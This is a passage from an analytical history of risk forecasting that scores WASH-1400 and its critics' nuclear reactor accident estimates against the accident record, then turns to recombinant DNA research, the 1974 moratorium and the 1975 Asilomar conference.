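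Analysts usually estimated each system's failure probability with a fault tree, a method Bell Labs developed in 1962 for a missile programme. A fault tree starts with the failure of a system and traces it back to possible causes. Suppose safety equipment needs both alternating and direct current. It loses power if either supply fails, so the two probabilities add. If each supply has a one in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance of losing power is about two in 1,000. Alternating current fails only if the grid and the plant's own generators are both down, so those two probabilities multiply, as long as the failures are independent. The analyst continues down the tree until each remaining cause is the failure of a part with a known failure rate, such as a pump or a valve.

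Reactors had run for too few years to supply most of these rates, so the team borrowed data from coal and oil plants, chemical works and other industries. The rates were typically uncertain by a factor of 3 to 10 in either direction. A computer repeatedly drew random values from these ranges to find how uncertain the combined result was. The team could compare its predictions with operating experience for two systems, and the predictions agreed with that experience within about a factor of two.

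Earlier fault trees had often given system failure probabilities of 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻⁹, largely because analysts counted only hardware failures. Rasmussen's team also counted human error and time out of service for testing and maintenance. It estimated that an operator would fail to open a manual valve about one time in 100 in some circumstances, while the valve itself would be stuck closed one time in 10,000. A component that is out of service for testing one hour a week is unavailable 0.6% of the time. Human error accounted for 60% of the estimated chance that the system that pumps water into Surry's core at low pressure would fail, and faulty hardware accounted for 16%.

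### Common-cause failure

Safety systems rely on spare equipment, so their estimated reliability depends heavily on whether the spares can fail together. Suppose that a plant has two pumps, needs only one, and each fails once in 100 demands. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together with probability

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or once in 10,000 demands.

If they are fully dependent, so that whatever stops one also stops the other, the probability is 0.01, or once in 100, and the second pump adds no safety. Real pumps lie somewhere between. They may share a power supply, a manufacturer or a technician who makes the same mistake on both. When Rasmussen's team had no better information, it sometimes took the geometric mean of the two extremes:

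√(0.0001 × 0.01) = 0.001, or once in 1,000 demands.

The team used this rule to estimate earthquake damage. It judged that a strong earthquake had a one in 1,000 chance of disabling any one safety system, and needed to estimate the chance that it would disable two. That chance would be one in a million if the failures were independent and one in 1,000 if they were fully dependent, so the team chose about 3 in 100,000, with an error factor of 30 either way.

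The rule allows for shared failures, but it has no physical basis. For the two pumps, it implies that about one failure in ten disables both. For equipment that fails once in 1,000 times, it implies that only about one failure in 30 does. There is no general reason why more reliable machines should share a smaller fraction of their failures. The possible error also grows with the number of spares. With three pumps, the chance that all fail is one in a million if failures are independent and one in 100 if they are fully dependent. The rule gives one in 10,000, which could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction.

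Most of the study relied on methods other than the geometric mean. The team traced shared parts through the fault trees, looked for operators and test procedures common to several systems, and checked whether treating a group of failures as one would change the result. GE and Epler had disagreed about how likely a reactor was to fail to shut down. For Peach Bottom, a GE-designed reactor, the team estimated a little over one failure per million demands, about 500 million times GE's figure but well below Epler's. The record of about 2,000 demands on shutdown systems could not show which estimate was right, because it supported only an upper limit of about one failure per 1,000 demands.

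### From one in a million to one in 17,000

The 1974 draft put the chance of a core melt at one in 17,000 per reactor-year, and the final report rounded it to one in 20,000. Rasmussen's preliminary figure had been one in a million. According to Wellock, the result surprised even Rasmussen and ended the influence of the one-in-a-million figure on regulators.

Rasmussen's May 1973 estimate was for a core melt with serious health consequences, while the figure of one in 17,000 covered every core melt, most of which the team expected to harm few people. The final report gave odds of about one in 3 million for an accident that killed ten or more people within a year. So the analysis showed that meltdowns, which the industry had regarded as not credible, were a realistic possibility, but not that deadly accidents were 60 times more likely than Rasmussen had told the commissioners. With 100 reactors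 running, the chance of a meltdown somewhere in the country was one in 200 each year, or about 14% over 30 years.

The team also found that different accidents mattered. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, and Rasmussen had based his early estimate on rupture of the reactor vessel. For Surry, the final report gave these figures per million reactor-years:

| Initial failure | Times it happens | Core melts that follow |
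|---|---|---|
| Rupture of the reactor vessel | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Large pipe break (over 6 inches) | 100 | 3 |
| Medium leak (2 to 6 inches) | 300 | 6 |
| Small leak (½ to 2 inches) | 1,000 | 20 |

In the estimates, small leaks caused the most core melts because they were ten times as common as large breaks, and the emergency pumps for them were not much more reliable than those for large breaks. At Peach Bottom, leaks contributed very little. The main risks there were that the plant would fail to remove the remaining heat after a routine shutdown, or would fail to shut down at all. At both plants, common faults and operators' mistakes mattered more than the spectacular accidents designers had prepared for.

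These results count against a simple account of insider bias. The AEC wanted a reassuring number, and Rasmussen had predicted one. A team of mostly insiders then did the detailed work and published a core-melt estimate far higher than its sponsors expected. The team may still have been too optimistic, but the method required them to count failures that earlier estimates had left out.

### How the executive summary presented the result

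The comparisons in the executive summary grew out of a section Ramey had added to the plan, which compared nuclear risks with those of cars, aeroplanes and lifts. The summary opened by concluding that the risks were "comparatively small". A chart indicated that other kinds of accident and disaster were about 10,000 times more likely than 100 reactors to kill large numbers of people. The summary put the chance of a reactor accident killing 1,000 or more people at one in a million a year, the same as for a meteorite. A table put an individual's annual chance of death at one in 4,000 from motor vehicles and one in 5 billion from reactors.

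The core-melt figure that had surprised the study's director came several pages later, in a set of questions and answers. One question was about the risk of a meltdown in the year 2000 if 1,000 reactors were running. Multiplying the report's figure by 1,000 gives a one-in-20 chance a year. According to the answer, this calculation was invalid because future reactors would be safer.

The charts also counted only deaths within about a year of an accident, a limit explained in a footnote. This made little difference for other disasters, but radiation can cause cancer decades later. According to a separate table in the summary, an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor-year would cause about 170 potentially fatal cancers a year, which comes to roughly 5,000 over 30 years. The same accident would kill fewer than ten people in the period the charts covered. The summary correctly described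 such increases as small compared with normal cancer rates, but the charts did not compare deaths from explosions or air crashes with the normal death rate.

Notes under the charts gave the uncertainty in the reactor probabilities as a factor of five either way. Like most published ranges for reactor risk, this one did not cover the possibility that the team had left out an important accident. The summary conceded that nobody could prove the team had included them all, but it called a significant omission unlikely. Wellock writes that the team presented its low probabilities with an assurance that "belied" the underlying uncertainty. Critics attacked the summary so strongly that the NRC withdrew its support for it in 1979.

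## Reactor accident estimates against the accident record

Critics of WASH-1400 had published their own forecasts, and a review panel had spent a year on the study's calculations, before the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary in January 1979. Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down.

### The critics' forecasts

The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), based in Cambridge, Massachusetts, was a prominent opponent of the study. In 1974 it and the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation, sent the AEC a joint report on the draft. Henry Kendall, a physics professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Sidney Moglewer, an analyst at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas, wrote the report. According to Gruss's *Union of Concerned Scientists Criticizes AEC Safety Report*, they put the risk of a reactor accident in the early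 1980s at over 400 times the study's figure. David Inglis, a physicist who worked on the joint report, explained the gap by saying that the AEC study came from people "whose bread and butter comes from the nuclear enterprise". Kendall and Moglewer had no such tie, but they wrote for organisations that campaigned on the issue, so they also had a stake.

"Risk" can mean the chance of an accident, or that chance multiplied by the harm, and Gruss's account fits either reading. The UCS chairman blamed methods that had failed to predict accident rates in the aerospace industry, which suggests that the dispute was at least partly about probability. If the factor of 400 applied to core melts, which the draft put at one in 17,000 per reactor-year, the critics' figure would be about one in 42, and American reactors should have had about 90 core melts in their first 3,840 reactor-years. They had one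 accident that could count as a core melt. If the factor applied instead to accidents that kill ten or more people, which the final study put at about one in 3 million per reactor-year, the critics' figure would be one in 7,500. The chance of no such accident in 3,840 reactor-years would then be 60%, against almost 100% on the study's figure, so the absence of such accidents favours the study by less than two to one.

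The UCS's next forecast, which Brown reported in *Cambridge-Based Scientists Predict Nuclear Related Deaths* in 1977, was more specific. The group expected more than 14,000 deaths from reactor accidents by 2000 if the United States followed a large nuclear programme. It also estimated perhaps a 1% chance of an accident that would kill nearly 100,000 people, mostly through cancer. Kendall expected "one or two or three major nuclear accidents" by the end of the century. Douglas Cooper, a Harvard environmental physicist who had advised the NRC, replied that WASH-1400 if anything overstated the results of an accident, because it was based on unusually bad weather.

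The size of the programme matters for scoring these forecasts. The Union of Concerned Scientists wrote in the preface to *The risks of nuclear power reactors* (1977) that the most ambitious plans would put as many as 1,000 large plants in operation by 2000. A steady rise from about 70 plants to 1,000 would have given about 12,000 reactor-years of operation. One to three major accidents would then mean a rate between one in 12,000 and one in 4,000 per reactor-year, only about two to five times WASH-1400's core-melt figure of one in 20,000. But 14,000 deaths from one to three accidents is more than 4,600 each, whereas Rasmussen's team expected most core melts to harm few people. If Kendall had the 1,000-plant programme in mind, the two sides disagreed much more about how much harm a core melt would cause than about how often one would happen.

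### The Lewis review

Morris Udall, who chaired the congressional committee that oversaw the NRC, was troubled that supporters of nuclear power were using WASH-1400 to help pass a law limiting companies' liability for accidents. At his request, the NRC appointed seven reviewers in July 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis. It picked both insiders and outside experts to represent a wide range of views. They included a manager from the electricity industry's research institute, a scientist from Brookhaven National Laboratory, an official of the Environmental Protection Agency and several university physicists.

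The *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, September 1978) called the study a conscientious and honest effort and its method sound. The reviewers could not tell whether its probabilities were too high or too low, because they had found errors in both directions and had no way to weigh them. Rasmussen's team had often adopted cautious assumptions from regulators, which tended to raise the estimates. So did giving operators no credit for improvising, as operators had done in 1975 when a cable fire disabled safety equipment at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. But the team had also treated common-cause failures inadequately and might have missed some kinds of accident, which would tend to lower the estimates. The reviewers were not convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human error added as little to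 the total risk as the study concluded.

The panel was sure, however, that the study "greatly understated" its error bounds, because the data were too sparse, common-cause failures could not be quantified and some of the statistical methods were wrong. In a footnote, Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist on the panel, questioned whether anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that the chance of a core melt was well below the limit that experience had already set. That limit was loose, since by the rule of three, about 400 reactor-years without a core melt supported an upper bound of only one in 130 per reactor-year.

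Lewis and colleagues also complained that the NRC had not adjusted its research or regulation to the study's findings about small leaks, routine disturbances and human errors.

The electricity industry's research institute commissioned a reply, Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*. It agreed with the panel on most issues but took a position on which way the study had erred. It concluded that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high and could not be too low by more than a factor of four. Applied to the figure of one in 20,000, that gives a most likely rate of one in 240,000 and a worst case of one in 5,000. The *Comparison* also found the study's error bars too small by a factor of 13, so the industry's consultants agreed with critics that the study was overconfident.

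### The regulator's partial withdrawal

In 1975 the NRC called WASH-1400 "a soundly based and impressive work". On 18 January 1979 its chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a new policy statement in which the NRC withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer regarded the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable. The NRC told its staff to send out the study only with a copy of the Lewis review, and not to use the study's probabilities as the principal basis for any regulatory decision. But staff could still use the figures to compare designs, and the NRC supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA).

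A few days later several of the people involved appeared on television in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*. Lewis said the review did not mean that nuclear power was less safe than people had thought, only that its safety was less clear. John Taylor of Westinghouse, a reactor manufacturer, pointed out that nobody had died in a nuclear accident at a power plant in more than twenty years, but a clean record of that length was compatible with a core-melt rate 150 times WASH-1400's estimate. Kendall no longer relied on a number, and argued instead that the uncertainties were too large to rule out that reactors were "genuinely unsafe", though he conceded that they might not be.

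### Three Mile Island and the precursor study

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island lost the feedwater that carries away its heat. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency supply. Part of the core melted. The accident combined a routine disturbance, a small leak and human error. Six months earlier, Lewis and colleagues had accused the NRC of neglecting these three sources of risk.

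WASH-1400 pointed to the right kind of accident but did not foresee the details. Minogue (1983), writing for the NRC in *Interim Research Information Letter 136*, said that probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) could predict the general sequence at Three Mile Island, but that it was poor at modelling operators who take a harmful action rather than fail to take a helpful one. Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory's *Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400* judged the accident consistent with the study's probability for a release of that size. The core melt was more surprising, because it came after about 400 reactor-years of commercial operation, when the chance of one having occurred was only about 2% at the study's rate of one in 20,000 per reactor-year.

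The NRC also followed the panel's advice to learn from smaller failures. Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, went through about 19,400 reports that plant operators had filed on events from 1969 to 1979. They chose 529 for detailed review and identified 169 as precursors, events that could have formed part of a serious accident. For each precursor, they used event trees to estimate the chance that severe core damage would have followed, given what had happened. They added up these chances and divided by the period's 432 reactor-years, which gave 1.7 to 4.5 severe accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, or 34 to 90 times WASH-1400's core-melt rate.

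Three Mile Island supplied about half the total, because severe damage had occurred there and its probability counted as 1. The fire at Browns Ferry and a 1978 loss of instruments at the Rancho Seco plant in California were the other two large contributors. William Cottrell, who directed the centre at Oak Ridge where the work took place, doubted that a single accident could establish the rate. In his preface he asked whether conditions in early 1979 implied such an accident every four years or every hundred. With about 70 reactors running, those rates are one accident per 280 reactor-years and one per 7,000.

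The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, reviewed the precursor study in September 1982 and concluded that its figure was 30 times too high. That would put the rate between about one in 7,000 and one in 18,000. According to Minogue, much of the difference arose because INPO's team added reactor-years up to 1982 without adding the precursors from those extra years, and assumed that repairs made after Three Mile Island had already lowered the risk. The team also gave operators more credit for coping with failures and rejected some of the precursors as irrelevant.

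Some of these corrections were reasonable. In the *ACRS Report on the Accident Sequence Precursor Study* (1983), the NRC's independent advisers noted that Minarick and Kukielka accepted that they might have overcounted by a factor of up to three. When NRC staff checked individual events, some supported INPO and others supported the precursor study. But the advisers pointed out that Minarick and Kukielka had tried to measure the risk in the 1970s. Repairs made after 1979 could not make that estimate wrong. The contractors eventually lowered their range slightly, to between 1.3 and 3.5 per 1,000 reactor-years.

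In the data for Siu and colleagues' 2016 report, American reactors ran for about 3,400 more reactor-years with no further core damage. The chance of this would have been about 1% if the rate had stayed at even the lowest revised figure, and between 60% and 82% at INPO's rates. INPO's rates fit the following decades better, perhaps partly because the accident that INPO discounted had forced operators to make their plants safer. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, reports that the same method gave a rate of only 1.6 per 10,000 reactor-years for 1980 and 1981. There were about as many precursors per year as before, but they were less serious.

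### Scoring the American estimates

For a small accident rate p and N reactor-years, the chance of exactly one accident is about

N × p × e^(−N × p)

The table applies this to three estimates from before Three Mile Island. In 1965, Planning Research Corporation gave the AEC an estimate of one in 500. WASH-1400 estimated one in 20,000, and the 1957 poll of experts gave one in a million.

| Estimate per reactor-year | Chance of exactly one accident in 400 reactor-years | Chance of exactly one accident in 3,840 reactor-years |
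|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 36% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 2% | 16% |
| 1 in a million | 0.04% | 0.4% |

In the spring of 1979 the most pessimistic estimate looked by far the best. Over the longer record, the outcome is more than 40 times as probable under WASH-1400's estimate as under either of the others. The longer record, in the second column, is the fairer test because counting only up to the day of an accident makes the rate look high. But WASH-1400 was probably somewhat optimistic. The outcome would have had a probability of 37% at a rate of one in 3,840, and 36% at the industry consultants' worst case of one in 5,000. At their preferred figure of one in 240,000, it would have had a probability of 1.6%.

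The three estimates refer to different events, however. WASH-1400's figure was for a core melt, which some analysts distinguish from core damage, a less severe state in which the fuel could release dangerous amounts of radioactivity. Siu and colleagues quote one NRC definition that reserves "core melt" for accidents in which much of the fuel melts and gets through the steel vessel. That did not happen at Three Mile Island, so by this definition the United States has had no core melts. The probability of having none would be 83% if WASH-1400's figure were right and 99.6% if one in a million were right, so the record is weak evidence for either figure over the other. The 1957 experts were judging a disaster in which the containment also failed, so Three Mile Island does not count against their figure either. The record shows only that such disasters are probably rarer than one in 1,300.

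The figure of one in 500 per reactor-year was an upper limit, and the accident record is consistent with it, although it would have been far too high as an estimate. With one accident in 3,840 reactor-years, the 95% upper limit is now about one in 800.

The record counts more heavily against GE's figure of one in 400 trillion for a failed shutdown. In June 1980 a GE-designed reactor at Browns Ferry only partly shut down when its operators tried to stop it, and they needed further attempts to stop it completely. Rasmussen's team had counted about 2,000 demands on shutdown systems. If the total had reached 3,000 by 1980, GE's figure would have given one failure a probability of one in 140 billion. Epler's one in 1,000 would have given exactly one failure a probability of 15%, and WASH-1400's estimate for a GE reactor, a little over one in a million, would have given it about 0.3%. A partial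 failure is weaker evidence than a complete one, but GE's figure is too small to be plausible even after any reasonable allowance for that.

### Chernobyl, Fukushima and the worldwide count

In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. In March 2011 a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. These accidents let analysts check estimates against the worldwide record, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes no comprehensive list of accidents, so they had to compile their own.

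The physicist Suvrat Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, counted only commercial reactors in which a significant amount of fuel had melted. He found eight in 15,247 reactor-years up to the end of 2012: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the three at Fukushima, two at Saint-Laurent in France and one at Greifswald in East Germany. That is one per 1,900 reactor-years. The result depends heavily on the definition, as these counts show (the first and last come from studies that Siu and colleagues summarise):

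| Accidents counted | Number | Reactor-years | Reactor-years per accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core damage in any reactor that ever supplied a grid, including early small ones | 11 | 14,400 | 1,300 |
| Significant melting in commercial reactors | 8 | 15,247 | 1,900 |
| The same, with Fukushima as one accident | 6 | 15,247 | 2,500 |
| Only reactors at Chernobyl and Fukushima | 4 | 14,500 | 3,600 |

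Rose and Sweeting (2016), in *How safe is nuclear power?*, put the rate of core-melt accidents at one per 3,704 reactor-years. They relied on lists compiled by the *Guardian* newspaper and the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool, and found little or no sign that the industry had learned from experience. They expected more than one further accident worldwide within a decade.

Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* gives a more recent total of more than 19,000 reactor-years worldwide by the end of 2021. With that total, Raju's eight accidents would give a rate of about one per 2,400 reactor-years. The additional 3,800 or so reactor-years passed without another core melt. At Rose and Sweeting's rate, the chance of that was about 36%, so it is not strong evidence against their rate.

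Raju wanted to test the safety claims that companies were making for new reactors in India. Areva, a French manufacturer, put the core damage frequency of its EPR design at about 7 in 10 million per reactor-year, or one in 1.4 million. The officials responsible for Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam gave one in 10 million, and a former head of India's Atomic Energy Commission had described the chance of an accident as "1-in-infinity". Raju began by treating all accident rates as equally plausible and then updated on the record. If n accidents have occurred in T reactor-years, the probability that the true rate is at or below a small claimed rate p is about

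(p × T)ⁿ⁺¹ ÷ (n + 1)!

For the EPR, p × T is 0.011, so at that rate the world's reactors should have had about a hundredth of an accident, but they had eight. The formula gives a probability of about 5 in 10²⁴ that the rate was as low as Areva's figure, or 3 in 10¹⁸ if Fukushima counts as one accident instead of three. Raju calls counting it as one incorrect because all three reactors contributed to the operating experience. That is right for estimating the rate, but the formula also assumes that accidents are independent, and one tsunami caused all three. Counting Fukushima as one accident is therefore safer for judging how strong the evidence is, though the choice makes no practical difference here.

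A more serious weakness of the test is that no EPR had started operating when Raju wrote, so he was comparing claims about a new design with accidents in old ones. He tried to allow for progress by letting the accident rate fall as the industry gained experience, and the probability for the EPR still came out at 1 in 100 billion or less. But he assumed that safety could have improved by at most a factor of 50 since the first commercial reactors. Areva's figure is about 740 times lower than the observed worldwide rate, so his assumption almost ruled out the claimed improvement in advance. The calculation shows that the old fleet was far less safe than the companies said the new reactors would be, but it cannot show that the new reactors are no better.

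Raju's more general objection to such figures is the one Epler had made to GE. Fukushima had 13 backup diesel generators, and the tsunami disabled 12 of them at once. If each had a one in ten chance of failing in a given year, independently of the rest, the chance of exactly 12 failing would be about one in 100 billion.

### Whether reactors are interchangeable

Siu and colleagues, writing for the NRC, consider accident rates from worldwide counts like these too coarse for decisions about particular plants, because plants differ and change over time. Among American boiling-water reactors alone, estimated core damage frequencies range from about 4 in a million to 80 in a million. Chernobyl had a design that no American power company used, and the French accidents happened in gas-cooled reactors. American operators also made many changes after Three Mile Island.

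This is a good argument against using the worldwide figure to score WASH-1400, which covered American water-cooled reactors. Even with Fukushima counted as one accident, Raju's formula gives a probability of only about one in 65,000 that the worldwide rate is one in 20,000 or lower, but Rasmussen's team never claimed that rate for Soviet or French reactors. The argument is a weaker defence of PRA in general. Analysts estimating the risk for a particular plant can always point to differences between it and the site of the last accident, and each accident prompts changes that make the record look out of date. Siu and colleagues concede that a large gap between worldwide counts and PRA results should prompt analysts to re-examine their models.

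The American accident record does not settle how much plants have improved. Siu and colleagues put the average estimated core damage frequency for operating American plants at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year, the same as WASH-1400's core-melt figure. They regard the match as largely a coincidence, since WASH-1400 did not quantify core damage from earthquakes and fires. Using only the American record, they get a mean of about 3 in 10,000, with a 90% range from 1 in 100,000 to 8 in 10,000. The average plant estimate is a sixth of that mean but well within the range. The timing of the one accident is weak evidence of improvement. If the risk had been constant over 3,840 reactor-years, there would have been an 11% chance of a single accident falling in the first 432.

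Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy* reports that the rate per reactor of accidents costing more than $20 million fell substantially after Chernobyl and has stayed roughly constant since. Rose and Sweeting had much less chance of detecting such a change because they worked with fewer, more severe accidents.

### Releases, deaths and other harm

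A forecaster can correctly estimate how often reactors melt but misjudge the consequences, which vary widely between accidents. Siu and colleagues report that Three Mile Island released about 0.55 terabecquerels (a unit of radioactivity) of iodine-131, a short-lived radioactive form of iodine, while Fukushima released 130,000 and Chernobyl 1.2 million. Raju nevertheless counts Three Mile Island among five accidents with large releases. Dropping it and counting Fukushima once would leave two, but his formula would still give Areva's claim about large releases a probability of only about 3 in 10 billion.

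WASH-1400 did well on Three Mile Island's consequences, since the Los Alamos analysts judged the accident's expected health effects "immeasurably small". The record is a weaker test of the UCS forecast of 14,000 deaths, because the United States had about 100 reactors instead of the 1,000 the forecast assumed. Those reactors ran for roughly 2,200 reactor-years between the forecast and 2000. At the rates implied by Kendall's one to three accidents, they had a 58% to 84% chance of avoiding a major accident, so someone who believed his forecast should also have expected no mass deaths. Three Mile Island counts against the UCS only to the extent that Kendall would have called it a major accident, since it caused almost none of the deaths that the group's average implied.

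The larger accidents abroad also caused few immediate deaths among the public. At Chernobyl the release began almost at once and the evacuation took more than ten hours to start, yet Siu and colleagues report no early deaths from radiation outside the plant. At Fukushima the evacuation began about six hours into the accident, before the first release. WASH-1400's charts, which counted only deaths within about a year, therefore look reasonable on the measure they used. Later cancers are much harder to count because doctors cannot tell those caused by radiation from ordinary ones. Estimates therefore depend on models of how low doses affect large populations. Some outside experts were less reassuring on later cancers from the start. A 1975 study group of physicists concluded in Physics Today that a major accident would probably harm health more than people had supposed, though the group did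 not review WASH-1400.

People who live through a nuclear disaster have higher rates of post-traumatic stress, depression and anxiety, according to Visualizing Energy. Rates are highest among clean-up workers, evacuees and people who lived closest. Neither WASH-1400's charts nor the UCS's forecast of deaths included these harms.

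## Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference

When biologists learned to splice genes in the early 1970s, scientists who wanted to do the experiments were the first to raise the alarm. In the reactor disputes, by contrast, the industry's critics raised the alarm while the industry mostly offered reassurance.

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by cutting DNA from different organisms and joining the pieces. Scientists usually put it into a bacterium, which copies it each time the cell divides. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, recall speculation that the added genes might make harmless microbes resist antibiotics, produce toxins or cause cancer. Biologists worried most about *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), because it was the standard laboratory bacterium and many of its strains live in the human gut. Unlike a spilled chemical, an escaped microbe could also multiply.

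### How biologists raised the alarm

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to join bacterial DNA to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Janet Mertz, a student in Berg's laboratory, described the work during a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, including a plan to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor, telephoned Berg to object. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a history by a former director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), describes how Berg consulted colleagues and then postponed putting the DNA into *E. coli*.

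SV40 had contaminated early polio vaccines, so several million people had received the virus by accident. About 100 scientists reviewed the data in January 1973 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, and found no sign that cancer rates had changed among the recipients. This gave some reassurance about SV40, but there were no comparable data on recombinant organisms.

Splicing was laborious until Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanley Cohen of Stanford found a much simpler method, which Boyer described at a conference in June 1973. Attendees voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. In the letter, the conference's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, warned that scientists might create hybrid viruses or plasmids "with biological activity of unpredictable nature". (A plasmid is a small ring of DNA that bacteria can often pass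 to one another.) Scientists began calling Berg to ask for materials. According to *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a Distillations article for the controversy's fiftieth anniversary, some callers described "some kind of horror experiment" and had not considered the dangers. The historian Yi argues in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) that the experiments Mertz and another student, John Morrow, planned in Berg's laboratory set off both the fear and the excitement.

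The academy asked Berg to lead a committee. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues, including Boyer, Cohen and James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other viruses. By every account, all scientists complied, although the request was voluntary.

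The signatories may not have thought a disaster was likely. Berg later told the researcher Grace that the committee members' true feeling was that the experiments "probably had little or no risk", but that none of them could say the risk was zero. His remarks appear in *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a study written for an AI safety institute on what the episode might teach about preparing for AI. Berg was speaking four decades after the event, when the outcome was known, so he may have understated the worry of 1974. Mertz remembered not wanting to be the person who "created a monster that killed a million people".

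### The 1975 conference

The moratorium was meant to last until an international conference, held at Asilomar in February 1975, could decide what to do next. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, count 155 participants, 21 of them journalists. The organisers invited people who were doing or considering recombinant DNA research, and experts on its possible hazards. Most of the voters therefore had a stake in the outcome. The French biologist Philippe Kourilsky, who attended, thought ecologists were missing, and the historian Sheldon Krimsky complained that the organisers had left out experts in health and the environment.

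Scientists who could splice genes often lacked expertise in epidemics. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with outbreaks of intestinal disease, asked members of one working group to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that could cause an epidemic. According to Fredrickson, they rather sheepishly admitted that they probably had too little experience. Anderson and William Smith, another British specialist, presented experimental evidence that K-12, the *E. coli* strain most laboratories used, was unlikely to pass its plasmids to other gut bacteria. The working group's report included similar calculations, but Fredrickson writes that the debate moved too fast for people to reflect on them.

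Discussion stalled over how dangerous each type of experiment was. On the last evening a panel of lawyers told the scientists that they could be personally liable if anyone was harmed, and Berg recalled that this "put the fear of God into the audience". The organisers stayed up that night to write a statement. It ended the moratorium, sorted experiments by apparent danger, matched each class to a level of containment and advised against a few experiments. The conference approved it by a show of hands, with four or five people opposed.

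Conscience may have motivated the scientists, but they also had a practical reason to appear careful. Many feared that the government would regulate them if they did not regulate themselves. Krimsky suggests that the organisers declined to publish one working group's dissent at length because visible disagreement might invite others to take control. The participants therefore had reason to play down the danger so they could do the experiments, but also to take it seriously in public so they could keep control of the rules.

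### The 1976 guidelines

An NIH committee turned the conference's principles into detailed rules, which the agency issued in June 1976. Scientists with NIH money had to follow them, and companies generally did so voluntarily. Each type of experiment received a physical containment level, from P1 to P4, and a biological one, from EK1 to EK3, named after K-12. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes them as follows:

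| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard microbiological practice |
| P2 | A few extra precautions, such as not creating aerosols |
| P3 | The whole laboratory kept under negative air pressure |
| P4 | Airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving, as for the most dangerous known pathogens |
| EK1 | The standard K-12 strain, which is unlikely to colonise the human bowel |
| EK2 | K-12 altered so that on average only one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory |
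| EK3 | An EK2 strain whose safety scientists had checked by feeding it to animals |

Biological containment was a newer idea than physical containment. Walls and airlocks depend on people using them properly, whereas a crippled bacterium should die even if somebody pours it down the sink. The EK2 standard allowed up to one bacterium in 100 million to survive. A litre of dense culture can hold about a trillion bacteria, so about 10,000 could remain alive. These would do harm only if their DNA was dangerous and they multiplied or passed it to hardier bacteria.

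### Those who thought the risk negligible

Bernard Davis, a bacterial physiologist at Harvard, gave the most developed argument for safety in a letter to Berg in September 1974. Davis wrote that bacteria in the human gut constantly pick up foreign DNA, so nature has probably already produced the same combinations as the laboratories would. If those combinations gave a bacterium an advantage, they would be widespread by now. Bacteria made in a laboratory would therefore probably lose out to wild ones, and only laboratory workers would run a risk of infection. The virologist Renato Dulbecco similarly argued that bacteria carrying tumour-virus DNA would disappear from the gut and needed no more precautions than the viruses themselves.

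Davis's argument had a gap, since some combinations that a biologist might want, such as a human gene in a bacterium, may never have occurred in nature. Berg later conceded to Grace that scientists now know cells and microbes take up foreign DNA all the time. In 1974 that idea was a reasonable inference, but few had tested it.

Watson reached the same conclusion in a different way. At the 1973 meeting on tumour viruses, the Yale virologist Francis Black said that five or ten deaths might be a small loss compared with the number of lives a cancer cure would save. Watson objected that the victims might have no connection with the research. A year later Watson signed the moratorium letter, but at Asilomar he called for an end to the moratorium without the restrictions a working group had proposed. Singer immediately asked what had changed in six months. By 1977 Watson was calling the affair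 "hopelessly overblown" and comparing it to the rush to build fallout shelters. Watson directed Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, which stood to lose from strict rules. He complained largely that nobody could measure the risks, an objection that applies to rules based on guesswork and equally to a guess that the risk was zero.

Others voted against the statement for reasons that had little to do with the size of the risk. Cohen would not endorse a document without seeing its final wording. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate in genetics, feared that the recommendations would become legislation. So only some of the dissenters can be counted as having forecast that the research was safe.

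### Those who thought the rules too weak

The most cautious participant at Asilomar was Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist who worked with hybrid viruses containing SV40 genes. He was the sole author of a minority report asking that experiments with animal-virus DNA wait until biologists had developed safer carriers for it. The next day his working group changed its report to endorse both physical and biological containment. Lewis knew these viruses as well as almost anyone and was building his career on them, so neither ignorance nor self-interest explains his position.

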